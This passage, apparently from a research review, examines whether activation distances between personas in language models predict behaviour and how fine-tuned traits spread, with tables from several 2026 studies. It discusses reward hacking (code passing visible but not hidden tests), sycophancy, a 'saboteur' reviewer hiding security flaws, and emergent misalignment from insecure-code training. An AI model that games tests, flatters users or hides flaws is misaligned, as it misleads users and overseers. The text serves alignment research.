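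| Weight on choices | Reviewer to saboteur | Reviewer to bard | Behaves more like the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | Bard |
| 1/3 | 0.13 | 0.40 | Saboteur |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | Saboteur |

Reporting results for choices and text separately is therefore safer. For choices that matter, such as whether the reviewer mentions a security flaw, one can also give the model a real task and check the outcome. Even then, some characters with different aims may act alike in every situation tested.

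### Why self-reports are a poor yardstick

Comparing characters' answers to a personality questionnaire would be much easier than comparing their behaviour, but a model's answers about itself may have little to do with what it does. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 chat models questionnaires on the Big Five traits and self-regulation, then tested them on tasks adapted from psychology. One task was a card game in which the model decided how many cards to turn over when some carried a penalty. In a test of sycophancy, the model answered a moral dilemma and then saw a user disagree.

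Only about 24% of the links between a self-reported trait and behaviour on a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction that research on people would predict, close to the 50% expected by chance. For the largest Qwen model, with 235 billion parameters, 82% of all links were in the expected direction. Han and colleagues used human patterns as their standard, so the low figures for the other models don't prove that self-reports contain no information about behaviour. A trait might predict behaviour differently in a model than in people. But a researcher can't safely assume that a model which describes itself as cautious will take fewer risks.

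Prompts that assign a character change a model's self-reports much more than its behaviour. When Han and colleagues told the models to be agreeable, the models' self-reported agreeableness rose sharply with all three styles of prompt, but the effect on sycophancy was small, inconsistent and often not statistically significant. A prompt for self-regulation likewise had no reliable effect on risk-taking in the card game. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet but none that reason at length before answering, so newer models may behave more consistently.

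Questionnaires could make an activation distance look better than it is. If the prompt says that a character is agreeable, the activations reflect that instruction and the questionnaire answers repeat it. The activations and answers would then agree even if the instruction hadn't changed the character's conduct.

### Allowing for noise

A low correlation between the two tables may mean that distance and behaviour are unrelated, or that one of the measurements is noisy. Measuring each distance twice on separate data helps to tell these apart. The correlation between the two results is the measurement's reliability, and the standard correction for noise is

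corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one table × reliability of the other)

If the observed correlation is 0.5 and the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.7, then

0.5 / √(0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 0.67

The figure of 0.67 is an estimate of how strongly the distances would be related if both measurements were free of noise. For a developer who wants to predict behaviour from a single noisy measurement, the relevant figure is 0.5.

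The reliabilities have to describe the same amount of data as the observed correlation. Suppose a researcher splits the questions in half to estimate reliability, but uses all of them for the correlation. The full table is more reliable than either half, and a standard formula estimates its reliability as 2r / (1 + r), where r is the reliability of one half. Reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 become about 0.89 and 0.82, which lowers the corrected correlation to 0.58. The correction also assumes that the errors in the two tables are unrelated, so it doesn't work if both tables use the same answers.

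### Shuffling names instead of pairs

Fifty characters form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs. A correlation of 0.06 would be statistically significant if these pairs were independent, but they aren't, because each character appears in 49 of them. If an odd batch of answers distorts the bard's vector, for example, all 49 of the bard's distances may rise together.

The usual remedy is the Mantel test, which shuffles the characters' names in one table and recomputes the correlation, perhaps 10,000 times. In one shuffle, the bard's whole row and column might move to the hermit's place, so its 49 distances stay together. If 200 of the shuffled tables have a correlation at least as high as the real one, the p-value is about 0.02. Shuffling the 1,225 distances individually would break up the rows and could make chance correlations look rarer than they are.

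A significant result can still depend on one or two characters. A dragon that is far from everyone in both activations and behaviour could produce much of the correlation, even if distance and behaviour are unrelated among the other 49 characters. Recomputing the correlation with each character left out in turn would reveal this. Computing a separate correlation for each character's distances also helps, as one of the studies below shows.

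### Comparing with the written descriptions

A test also needs a simple baseline. The prompts for a conflict-averse pediatrician and a peace-loving nurse are similar as text, and anyone could guess that the two will behave alike. A small text model can compute the distance between the descriptions without the larger model's activations. If this distance predicts behaviour equally well, the activations have added nothing to the prediction.

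A partial correlation estimates what the activations add. Write r(A, B) for the correlation between activation distance and behavioural distance, and D for the distance between descriptions. Then

partial correlation = (r(A, B) − r(A, D) × r(B, D)) / √((1 − r(A, D)²)(1 − r(B, D)²))

Suppose activations correlate with behaviour at 0.5, descriptions correlate with behaviour at 0.45, and activations and descriptions correlate with each other at 0.7. The partial correlation between activations and behaviour, controlling for descriptions, is about 0.29, so much of the original 0.5 reflects information that the descriptions also contain.

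This comparison is possible only for characters that have a description. A model that has become malicious through fine-tuning has none, and this is the case in which a developer would most like to use activations. Success with prompted characters is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the same distance works for characters produced by fine-tuning.

### A test with 2,000 characters

Xu and colleagues carried out much of this kind of test in *PersonaManifold*, published in September 2026, using about 2,000 characters in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The vectors came from 40 questions adapted from personality questionnaires. To measure behaviour, they had a language model write 180 questions based on six other psychological frameworks, covering subjects such as moral judgement and attitudes to risk. They kept the 150 that drew sufficiently varied answers, 48 multiple-choice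 and 102 open-ended. When calculating behavioural distance, they gave the multiple-choice answers a weight of one third and the open-ended answers two thirds.

The team used triplets instead of correlating two tables. Each triplet has an anchor character, one character that behaves like it and one that doesn't. A distance measure gets the triplet right if it places the similar character nearer to the anchor. The team built 10,000 triplets and used them to compare several distance measures, including one that follows a path through other characters.

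The path distance assumes that the characters lie on a curved surface, so that a straight line between two of them may pass through a region where no character lies. It also treats a difference as larger if it is in a direction along which nearby characters rarely vary. For each character i, the team finds the neighbouring characters and the main directions v₁, v₂, … in which they vary, with variances λ₁, λ₂, …. The length of a step u from character i is then

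length of u at i = √((u · v₁)² / (λ₁ + ε) + (u · v₂)² / (λ₂ + ε) + …)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This resembles a Mahalanobis distance with a different scale around each character. The length of a link between neighbours i and j is the average of the values computed at its two ends:

link(i, j) = ½ (length of xⱼ − xᵢ at i + length of xᵢ − xⱼ at j)

The path distance between two characters is the total length of the shortest chain of links connecting them. If A links to B with length 2, B links to C with length 3 and there is no shorter route, then the path distance from A to C is 5, even if the straight-line distance between them is much smaller.

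| Distance | Llama-3.1-8B, choices only | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 59.8% | 61.5% | 61.0% | 60.1% |
| Euclidean | 60.2% | 62.1% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 62.5% | 64.3% | 63.9% | 63.0% |
| Path with Euclidean links | 63.8% | 65.8% | 65.1% | 64.3% |
| Path distance | 65.2% | 68.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |

The path distance was best in all three models. It was also best when the team scored behaviour by choices alone, so its advantage doesn't come only from similar writing. Its lead over Euclidean distance was largest for pairs whose path was much longer than the straight line between them (70.6% against 58.9% in Llama) and almost disappeared where the two lengths were similar (65.2% against 63.8%).

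These scores are low considering how easy the triplets should be. The similar character came from the 5% that behaved most like the anchor, the other came from the 20% that behaved least like it, and the second had to be at least three times as far from the anchor in behaviour. Even the best distance got about a third of the triplets wrong, where guessing would get half wrong. If both distances followed bell curves, a score of 68.2% on such extreme cases would require a correlation of only about 0.2 between distance in activations and distance in behaviour, and 62.1% would require about 0.13.

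Some of the misses may be due to errors in the benchmark's labels. Psychology students who read the characters' answers agreed with the labels in 86.1% of 200 sampled triplets. If the students were right in every disagreement, and the label errors were unrelated to the activations, the path distance's score would rise to about 75%. But the students saw only ten answers per character, so they were probably wrong in some of the disagreements.

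The scores may also be slightly too high because the team picked each model's layer for its agreement with behaviour and tuned other settings on the same held-out characters. The choice of layer matters almost as much as the formula. At layers 4 to 8 of Llama, the path distance scored 63.1%, little better than Euclidean distance at the chosen layer. If the team used the path distance to select the layers, that may also have given it an advantage over the other distances.

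The most important gap is that the team didn't compare its distances with the written descriptions. Text similarity alone might have reached 68%. In the open-ended questions, characters describe what they would do, so their answers are closer to self-reports than their behaviour in a card game or a real code review would be. The path distance also needs many characters. In Llama, it uses roughly 110 neighbours for each one, so one couldn't compute it the same way for a set of 50. No independent replication seems to have appeared yet.

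### The default Assistant may be a special case

Distance from the default Assistant may predict behaviour much better than distance between two other characters. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), Llama-3.1-70B wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles as each of 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. The model then read the summaries, either as the Assistant or as one of the characters, and answered whether it had written them.

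When the model answered as the Assistant, it claimed fewer summaries by characters whose activations were further from the Assistant's. The correlation was −0.88, although the paper gives −0.83 in another passage. When the model answered as other characters, the correlation averaged −0.26, ranging from −0.74 for Shakespeare to +0.29 for the conspiracy theorist, who was more likely to claim summaries by characters further away.

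Testing only distances from the Assistant would have made activation distance look like a very good measure of similarity in behaviour. The results were also asymmetric. As the pirate, the model claimed 97% of the dragon's summaries, but as the dragon it claimed only 30% of the pirate's. No ordinary distance can capture this difference, because the distance between two characters is the same in both directions.

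Recognising a summary is an unusual kind of behaviour and probably depends heavily on style. G. used layer 5 of 80, where the correlation with the Assistant's answers was strongest, but its absolute value was at least 0.74 at every layer. A similar comparison for risky or harmful choices would show whether the Assistant is also special in those choices.

### Agreement with human impressions

Comparing a model's activations with human opinions gives a much higher correlation. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) used 77 million ratings of fictional characters by online volunteers, on scales such as cowardly to brave. They treated two scales as similar if characters who scored high on one also tended to score high on the other, then compared these similarities with those between trait vectors from Qwen2.5-7B.

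Across 385 scales, the two tables had a correlation of 0.765. None of 10,000 shuffles of the trait names produced a correlation close to this. Removing pairs from groups of closely related scales lowered the correlation to 0.708, so near-synonyms explain only a small part of the agreement. The two main directions among the model's trait vectors resembled competence and warmth, which psychologists have long found in people's impressions of one another.

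Part of the agreement may come from how the team built the vectors. For each end of a scale, the team prompted the model to play the five characters whom the volunteers had rated most extreme. Two scales that people rate similarly would often share characters, which could make their vectors similar too. But most of the agreement doesn't depend on the character names. When the team used only the trait words, the correlation across 220 scales fell from 0.775 to 0.635.

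This is good evidence that the model has learned which traits people think go together. It doesn't show that distance predicts how the model behaves, because the study compares traits rather than characters, and the ratings describe people in fiction rather than the model's behaviour. A model could learn from novels that kind people are usually honest, and place the two traits close together, yet still invent facts when told to be kind. To test for this, researchers would have to give the model each trait and measure its honesty.

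Geng and colleagues also tried to infer the personalities of 256 other characters from their quoted lines. They projected the activations for each character's dialogue onto the trait vectors and compared the resulting profile with the volunteers' ratings. The median correlation was 0.33, much lower than the agreement between the trait tables. Some of the failures came from characters whose speech is misleading. Little John's blunt lines made him seem cold and self-interested, but people who know the Robin Hood stories rated him as a warm companion. The same method could make a saboteur who writes like a careful reviewer seem more benign than they are.

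## Testing whether distance predicts what training spreads

Distance might predict how alike two characters behave without predicting whether training one would change the other. To test this, researchers have to measure distances in the original model, fine-tune it in one context, and then check how much the new behaviour appears in other contexts. They have to measure distances first because fine-tuning also changes activations, so a distance measured afterwards may only reflect spread that has already happened. In the tests so far, contexts and traits that start out closer tend to share more of the effects of training. But the relation is moderate, and nobody seems to have shown that distance improves on predictions made from behaviour alone.

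### Fifteen contexts and four behaviours

Zhao and colleagues propose that the default persona influences a model's behaviour under every other persona. They call this the Persona Hierarchy Model. If they are right, training in a context close to the default should change the default persona and so affect behaviour widely, while the effects of training in a distant context should mostly stay in that context.

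The team tested whether distance predicts what training spreads using four behaviours. One came from an incident at OpenAI, in which rewarding a chatbot for creature metaphors under a nerdy persona led it to mention goblins in unrelated conversations. The others were shortening the reasoning on mathematics problems, confirming a user's wrong answer (sycophancy), and writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones (reward hacking). For each behaviour, the team fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-4B and one of Llama-3.1-8B under each of 15 system prompts, such as "You are a helpful assistant" or an instruction to be an angel, which made 120 copies in total.

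They tested each copy under its own training prompt and under others, leaving out prompts that openly ask for the behaviour, and computed

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under the other prompts

After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under the others, a narrowness of 16.6 points. After training under a prompt for a playful mentor, narrowness was 61.9 points. A low value can also mean that the model barely learned the behaviour, since rates of 10% and 0% give the same narrowness as rates of 100% and 90%.

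The team compared narrowness with each prompt's cosine distance from the default, using vectors averaged over web texts before any fine-tuning. Behaviour trained under more distant prompts stayed narrower:

| Mean correlation between distance and narrowness | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson (fit to a straight line) | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Spearman (agreement in order only) | 0.60 | 0.47 |

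The paper's abstract describes this as a correlation with similarity to the default, but the experiments measured distance.

The 120 models provide less independent evidence than their number might suggest, because the four behaviours used largely the same prompts. Each model therefore supplies only about 15 different distances, and one unusual prompt can affect all four correlations. The higher Pearson values may also mean that a few very distant prompts account for much of the relation. Zhao and colleagues say that distance predicts only which contexts will be relatively narrow, not how far a given behaviour will spread.

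A developer also can't use distance from the default to identify dangerous data. In the insecure-code experiment, a language model could learn either secure or insecure code with no persona prompt. The training context is at distance zero in both cases, so the Persona Hierarchy Model predicts that either lesson will spread widely. It doesn't predict that training on insecure code will make the language model praise Nazis, because that depends on what the language model learns from the answers.

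### Moving a context closer to the default

A correlation between prompts could have many causes, so the team also tried changing the distance. They fine-tuned Qwen to answer under the playful-mentor prompt as it would with no system prompt, using 8,000 ordinary web texts. Then they trained the target behaviours under the playful prompt. For comparison, they trained the model to answer under the playful prompt as it would under other personas. They also tried training it to answer as one unrelated persona (an echo of extinct societies) the way it would as another (an amnesiac).

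| First stage of training | Distance of playful prompt from default | Narrowness, goblins | Narrowness, sycophancy | Narrowness, reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Playful answers like default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Playful answers like amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Playful answers like angel | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Playful answers like competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
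| Echo answers like amnesiac | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Bringing the playful prompt close to the default made all three behaviours spread more widely, but a shorter distance didn't always mean wider spread. Goblin mentions were narrower at a distance of 0.0100 (58.9) than at 0.0137 (55.0), and the angel and amnesiac rows are also out of order for sycophancy and reward hacking. Such small differences may not mean much, because in the last row the distance hardly changed, yet sycophancy became 9.1 points less narrow and reward hacking 7.5 points narrower.

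The size of the effect varies even more. Alignment with the default removed 94% of the distance and 78% of the narrowness for sycophancy, but only 17% of the narrowness for goblin mentions. So a prompt can be very close to the default by this measure and still confine most of what the model learns under it. The goblin data may be a special case, because the team had generated them with the playful-mentor prompt plus an instruction to always mention a goblin, so the answers already matched that prompt in style.

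A related experiment first trained one behaviour with no system prompt, then trained the same or another behaviour under a persona. When both stages taught goblin mentions, narrowness fell from 63.5 to 4.8. Much of this drop is unsurprising, since the first stage alone had already brought the rate of goblin mentions under other prompts to 46.4%. But the second stage raised that rate further, to 68.0%, whereas persona training without the first stage produced only 0.4%, so something about the first stage had made later training spread. The effect also appeared across behaviours, with the narrowness of sycophancy falling from 20.7 to 7.4 after goblin training.

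### Rival explanations

These interventions change more than distance. Training a model to answer the same way under two prompts also teaches it to ignore the difference between them. Later training under one prompt would then carry over to the other, and the smaller distance could be a by-product. Separating these explanations would require changing either the distance or the model's answers while holding the other fixed.

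The team's proposed method for confining a behaviour shows that distance alone doesn't determine how far the behaviour spreads. They trained under "You are a helpful assistant" while penalising any change in how the model answers with no system prompt. The narrowness of goblin mentions rose from 16.6 to 56.5 in Qwen, and that of reward hacking from −0.5 to 63.5. The starting model and training prompt, and therefore the distance, were the same with and without the penalty, so a forecast based on distance can hold only for a given training method.

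Distance could also reflect the wording of the prompt rather than the character it describes. Zhao and colleagues' list includes a string of random text, which describes no character, and three prompts that ask for one of the trained behaviours. Asking for bad behaviour during training, a technique called inoculation prompting, can keep that behaviour from appearing elsewhere, perhaps because the request already accounts for it. If those prompts are also far from the default, they would strengthen the correlation for reasons unrelated to personas. The team could check this by leaving those prompts out or by comparing the prompts' texts with a small text model, but it reports neither check.

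Some of its other results do suggest that unusual wording isn't enough. When the team trained Llama on risky financial advice, a prompt telling the model it was a homunculus gave a narrowness of 39.3. Three other unusual prompts, a code string, a future date and a session number, gave only 8.2 to 20.5. This fits the idea that a distinct persona confines what the model learns better than an arbitrary marker does, but the team didn't report how far these prompts were from the default.

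Studies of inoculation prompting give mixed evidence on how much a prompt's wording matters. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) examines which prompts bring back a suppressed behaviour. In two sizes of Qwen2.5 and with two behaviours, activation similarity to the training context predicted a behaviour's return better than similarity in words or textual meaning. But the activations came from the fine-tuned model, so they couldn't have been used to forecast the result before training. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tied misbehaviour to prompts containing an invented token. Negated versions of these prompts often still triggered the misbehaviour, although this varied widely between training runs. The model apparently responded more to the token than to the prompt's meaning.

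Distance may also predict spread for a reason that involves neither wording nor character. Zhao and colleagues replaced some of a fine-tuned model's activations with those of the original model and measured how much of the new behaviour disappeared. Narrow behaviours depended more on activations at the system prompt, while broad ones depended more on activations at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which is the same in every context. They interpret the activations at this marker as carrying the default persona, but they also measured their distances at the end of it. If training attaches a behaviour to the activations there, the behaviour should reappear under any prompt that produces similar activations, whether or not that prompt and the training context share a persona.

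### Distances between values

The clearest comparison with a text baseline concerns traits rather than whole characters. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 66 values from Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave. They fine-tuned four base models on 49 of the values, one value at a time, with two training methods. They then scored each fine-tuned model on all 66, using scenarios in which two values would lead to different actions. They expressed a rise in a value's score as a share of the largest rise possible, as Domingues and colleagues did for harmful behaviours, and a fall as a share of the score before training. A drop from 0.6 to 0.3 is therefore an effect of −0.5.

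Before training, the team computed several kinds of vector for each value, including a trait vector made from supporting and opposing responses. The best activation-based methods had a Spearman correlation of 0.45 with the effects of training, compared with 0.05 for similarity between the values' written descriptions. The team chose the layer for the trait vectors by how well it worked for steering, not by how well it matched the outcome, so this choice shouldn't have inflated the correlation.

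Descriptions are a weak baseline, though. When the team applied the same small text model to example responses instead, its predictions improved substantially but were still worse than those of the activation methods. Part of the activation methods' advantage over descriptions therefore comes from using examples of the value being applied, which doesn't require access to activations.

Training on one value can affect a second more than training on the second affects the first. Liu and colleagues averaged the effects in the two directions, and the averages still had a correlation of 0.89 with the original effects. This is roughly the highest correlation any symmetric measure could reach, so asymmetry can't be the main reason the best methods reached only 0.45.

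### Distance from the training data

Developers may also want to know which questions a fine-tuned model will give bad answers to. Li and colleagues measured the cosine distance between each of 822 user prompts and the average training prompt, using the model before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the model on insecure code or bad advice and had a judge score its answers for evil. Answers to prompts closer to the training data had higher evil scores, with an average Spearman correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Without the fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07.

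The team calculated the correlation of −0.73 by sorting prompts by distance, averaging the scores in groups of up to 20 and correlating the averages. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual prompts. If the relation were linear with independent noise, a correlation of only about −0.23 across single prompts would produce −0.73 across groups of 20. The team also reports the best layer for each setting, although the relation appears at many layers.

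Distance predicted poorly when the team reworded questions without changing their meaning. In three models, its correlations with the resulting changes in evil scores were −0.23, −0.03 and +0.07. A direction fitted to predict the scores did better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.42, but fitting it requires answers from a model that has already gone through the training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also fitted a predictor to prompt activations from before fine-tuning. It accounted for 20–50% of the variation in alignment scores on held-out questions. The activations evidently contain more information about what training will change than a single distance captures.

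Li and colleagues take their results as evidence against the idea that the fine-tuned model has acquired an evil persona. When they prompted models to be evil instead of fine-tuning them, the average correlation with distance was only −0.08. But the correlation varied widely between models, from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma. A villain prompt also applies to every question, while fine-tuning could make a villain more likely mainly in contexts that resemble the training data. The comparison is therefore good evidence against a villain who appears everywhere, but it doesn't rule out one who appears in some contexts more than others, which the persona selection model allows.

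### Forecasting spread from behaviour alone

A much simpler forecast doesn't use activations. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice or sycophantic answers in one domain, such as medicine, and measured how often the same behaviour appeared in others, such as home repair. For each pair of domains, the two rates approximately followed

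Φ⁻¹(rate in the new domain) = α + β Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 16%, 50% and 84% become about −1, 0 and 1. If α is −0.5 and β is 0.6, a model that gives unsafe advice 50% of the time in the training domain is at 0, and the forecast for the new domain is −0.5, or 31%. At 84% in the training domain, the forecast is 0.1, or 54%. With a larger slope β, the behaviour grows faster in the new domain as the model learns it in the training domain.

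To test the forecast, the team fitted each line to four of the models and predicted the fifth. The median R² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. Seven of the 50 tests for unsafe advice had a negative R², meaning the predictions were worse than using the held-out model's average. The high values are partly due to the wide range of training strengths, since the learning rates ran from far too small to very large. A typical error was about 10 percentage points for both behaviours.

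For unsafe advice, the slope depends on which layers the training changes. When the team trained on medical advice and tested on home repair, updating only the first three layers gave a slope of 0.63, and updating only the last three gave 0.37. Updating the later layers gave the lower slope in 48 of 50 comparisons. The team also paired runs that had learned the behaviour about equally well. In pairs where both runs gave unsafe answers at least half the time in the training domain, the run that updated the last layers had a lower rate in other domains, by a median of 28 percentage points. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference. Common ways of restraining training, such as weight decay, mostly made models learn less in both domains and left the slope nearly unchanged.

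This forecast needs the rate in the training domain, so a developer can make it only after training the model. It also needs a separate line for each pair of domains, fitted to other models already trained and tested. And it covers spread between subjects, whereas Zhao and colleagues studied spread between system prompts, so their correlation of 0.72 and the R² of 0.67 come from different tests.

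### What distance would have to add

One could compare the two approaches directly by adding distance to the behavioural forecast:

Φ⁻¹(rate in the new context) = α + β Φ⁻¹(rate in the training context) + γ × distance

The distance is constant within one pair of contexts, so its effect can't be separated from α. The test therefore requires fitting one equation to many pairs and then predicting pairs left out of the fit. If γ is negative and the prediction errors are smaller than without the distance term, distance adds information that the rate in the training context doesn't provide. Distance would be most useful for pairs no one has tried, because nobody can fit a separate line for them.

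Distance would also have to predict better than simpler methods. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* found that the task matters more than the subject, so knowing that a model trained on bad advice will next work as a tutor may be enough to predict problems. Some questions also tend to get bad answers whatever the training data. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.3 between how harmless a misaligned model's answers were and how harmless the pretrained model's answers to the same questions had been.

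The test prompts have to include some that resemble the training data, because models like those of Dubiński and colleagues misbehave mainly on such prompts. Without them, a test could show no spread. Any distance measure would then look useless unless it had predicted no spread, in which case it would look perfect.

Distance also can't capture the effect of which layers are trained. Two training runs can start from the same model and data, and so the same distances, but spread behaviour to different extents because one updates early layers and the other late ones. The equation would need a term for the training method, or every run would have to use the same method.

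In research on factual knowledge, a measurement of activations has passed a test of this kind. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) covers 70 relations between facts in eleven models. It measures how well a linear method can read each relation from the activations, then fine-tunes the model on a new relation built on the old one. The linear measure was a better predictor of how well the new relation generalised than the model's recall of the original facts, and it remained predictive after controlling for recall, the size of the relation and how often its subjects appear. An equivalent result for characters would be that distance predicts spread even between contexts where the model behaves equally well before training.

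## What steering can and cannot show about distance

A correlation between distance and behaviour doesn't show that the measured directions affect what the model does. Steering tests this by changing the activations along those directions. If steering along a direction produces the behaviour, that direction can cause it. But the model may normally produce the behaviour in some other way, and equal steps along the direction may not be equal changes of character.

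### Adding a vector and checking the result

While the model writes, the experimenter replaces the activation h at one layer with

h + αv

where v is the vector and α is the dose. Any large enough push can change a model's answers, so the experimenter also adds random vectors of the same length. If v makes a reviewer hide security flaws and the random vectors don't, the direction matters and not only the size of the push. Plotting behaviour against dose then shows whether it changes smoothly, jumps or levels off. The experiments with the Assistant Axis and with autoencoder features followed the same logic.

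Even when steering clearly succeeds, it may work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* for a related method called activation patching, which copies part of an activation from one run of the model into another instead of adding a chosen vector. Suppose that the activation at one layer is (0, 0) for a reviewer and (2, 0) for a saboteur, and that later layers use only the second number. That number is 0 for both characters, so whatever makes the saboteur behave differently must reach the output by another route. An experimenter copies the saboteur's activation into the reviewer's, but only along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The difference (2, 0) has a projection of √2 onto that direction, so the reviewer's activation becomes (1, 1). This changes the second number and may therefore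 change the output, even though that number never differs between the two characters in ordinary use.

A larger effect isn't necessarily better evidence either. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, who note that other researchers dispute how Makelov and colleagues interpreted their main case, compared copying one learned direction with copying the whole activation. In a film-review task with Qwen2.5-0.5B, the direction alone moved the model's preference for "terrible" over "great" about three times as far as the whole activation did. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up:

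effect of the whole = effect of the direction + effect of the rest

1 = 3 + (−2)

The rest of the activation therefore pushes the answer back. Training the direction to match the effect of the whole activation, rather than to have the largest possible effect, removed most of the excess. Researchers don't train ordinary trait vectors to maximise their effect, but picking the layer where a vector steers best may also favour exaggerated effects.

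### Equal doses and unequal changes

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, tested how behaviour depends on dose. They used Chen and colleagues' method to build vectors for both ends of each Big Five trait in Qwen2.5-7B, added each vector at doses from −1 to 2, and scored the model on an adapted personality questionnaire. The scores rose almost linearly with dose for every vector except "dependable", and most correlations were above 0.9.

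A high correlation can hide very unequal steps, though. The team also had a language model rate each trait from 0 to 100 in answers to other questions:

| Vector | Dose −1 | Dose 0 | Dose 1 | Dose 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |

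Carelessness rises unevenly, by 2, 81 and 12 points over three equal increases in dose, yet its correlation with dose is 0.93. The score for "dependable" can hardly rise because the model is already dependable, which the team attributes to the model's training.

Adding and subtracting vectors mostly worked as expected on the questionnaire. "Outgoing" plus "compassionate" raised both extraversion and agreeableness, while "outgoing" minus "compassionate" kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. Subtracting "solitary" from "outgoing" raised extraversion further than "outgoing" did alone. In the 0–100 ratings, "inventive" and "nervous" scored 87.9 and 44.8 on their respective traits when added together, almost the same as when the team added them separately. But in many of the pairs that Zeng and colleagues tested, the vectors weakened each other, so one can't assume that traits will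 combine this way.

The side effects of steering are better evidence about distance. The "nervous" and "careless" vectors have a cosine of 0.60. If they are about equally long, a dose of 2 of "nervous" moves the activation 1.2 times as far along the careless direction as a dose of 1 of "careless" does. Yet the carelessness score is only 18.2 with the "nervous" dose, compared with 83.8 with the "careless" dose. Evidently, two vectors can have quite similar directions but different effects on behaviour.

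The questionnaire is a weak measure of character because the model only describes what it would do, as it does with Xu and colleagues' open-ended questions. The team had GPT-4o turn the questionnaire's items into scenarios, such as preparing for a job interview, and another language model rated the answers from 1 to 5. This is better than asking the model to rate its own personality, which Han and colleagues found to be a poor guide to behaviour. The ratings also agreed well with those of three human experts (average correlation 0.91).

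### Different vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering can't identify a single vector as the model's representation of a trait. For small doses,

change in output ≈ αJv

where the matrix J records how strongly each output score responds to each number in the activation. If some vector n has no effect on the output, then Jn = 0, and v and v + n have the same effect.

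Suppose that an activation has two numbers and the output is three times the first, so J = (3, 0). Take two vectors:

v = (1, 5), w = (1, −5)

Both vectors raise the output by 3α, but their cosine is (1 − 25)/26 = −0.92. If they represented two characters, the characters would behave identically even though their vectors point in nearly opposite directions. A low cosine between two character vectors therefore doesn't establish that the characters differ.

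To see whether this happens in practice, Venkatesh and Kurapath built steering vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They added random perpendicular vectors to each one and had classifiers score the resulting text. The additions changed the trait scores by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the researchers' threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect. The cosines between the steering vectors and the first principal component of the activations ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores never differed by more than about 0.25 standard deviations.

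Small differences like these are convincing only if both vectors change the trait substantially, because two vectors that have little effect can also look equivalent. This is a particular concern with the principal component, whose sign is arbitrary, so adding it may lower a trait instead of raising it. The random vectors in the main test also had a length of only 1, so adding one may barely change a steering vector. If the steering vector had a length of 5, for example, the sum would have a cosine of 0.98 with the original.

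When the team made the random vectors as long as the steering vectors, the output did change. The figures below are distances between the model's next-token scores for formality:

| Comparison | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| No steering and steering with v | 119 | 44 |
| Steering with v and with v plus a perpendicular vector | 64 | 41 |
| Steering with v and with a random vector instead | 137 | 58 |

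The perpendicular vectors were about as disruptive as any random vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath take the lower values in the second row, compared with the third, as evidence that they were less disruptive, but replacing v with a random vector also removes the effect of v. If the effect of removing v and the effect of adding the random vector are perpendicular, the Pythagorean theorem gives a combined distance of √(119² + 64²) = 135 for Llama and √(44² + 41²) = 60 for Qwen, very close to the third row. The experiments show that different vectors can leave similar scores on one trait, which is weaker than showing that they have the same effect on everything the model writes.

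The work covers only two models and five traits, at one middle layer per model. J also depends on the prompt, so a component that has no effect in a conversation about gardening could matter when the model reviews code. The work estimates how much of the space is inert from how activations vary over 200 prompts, but it doesn't verify that the remaining directions have no effect on the output. Steering along a direction in which activations rarely vary could still have a strong effect.

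### Do natural activations avoid the problem?

One reply is that the algebra allows any vector, but a trained model may use only part of the space. If no real character's activations had a 5 or −5 in the ignored position, the example above would never arise, and distances between natural activations could still be meaningful.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, provide some support for this. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The average activations for the seven answers lay around a loop, and so did the model's probabilities for the seven days. The team fitted curves to both and correlated the distances between answers:

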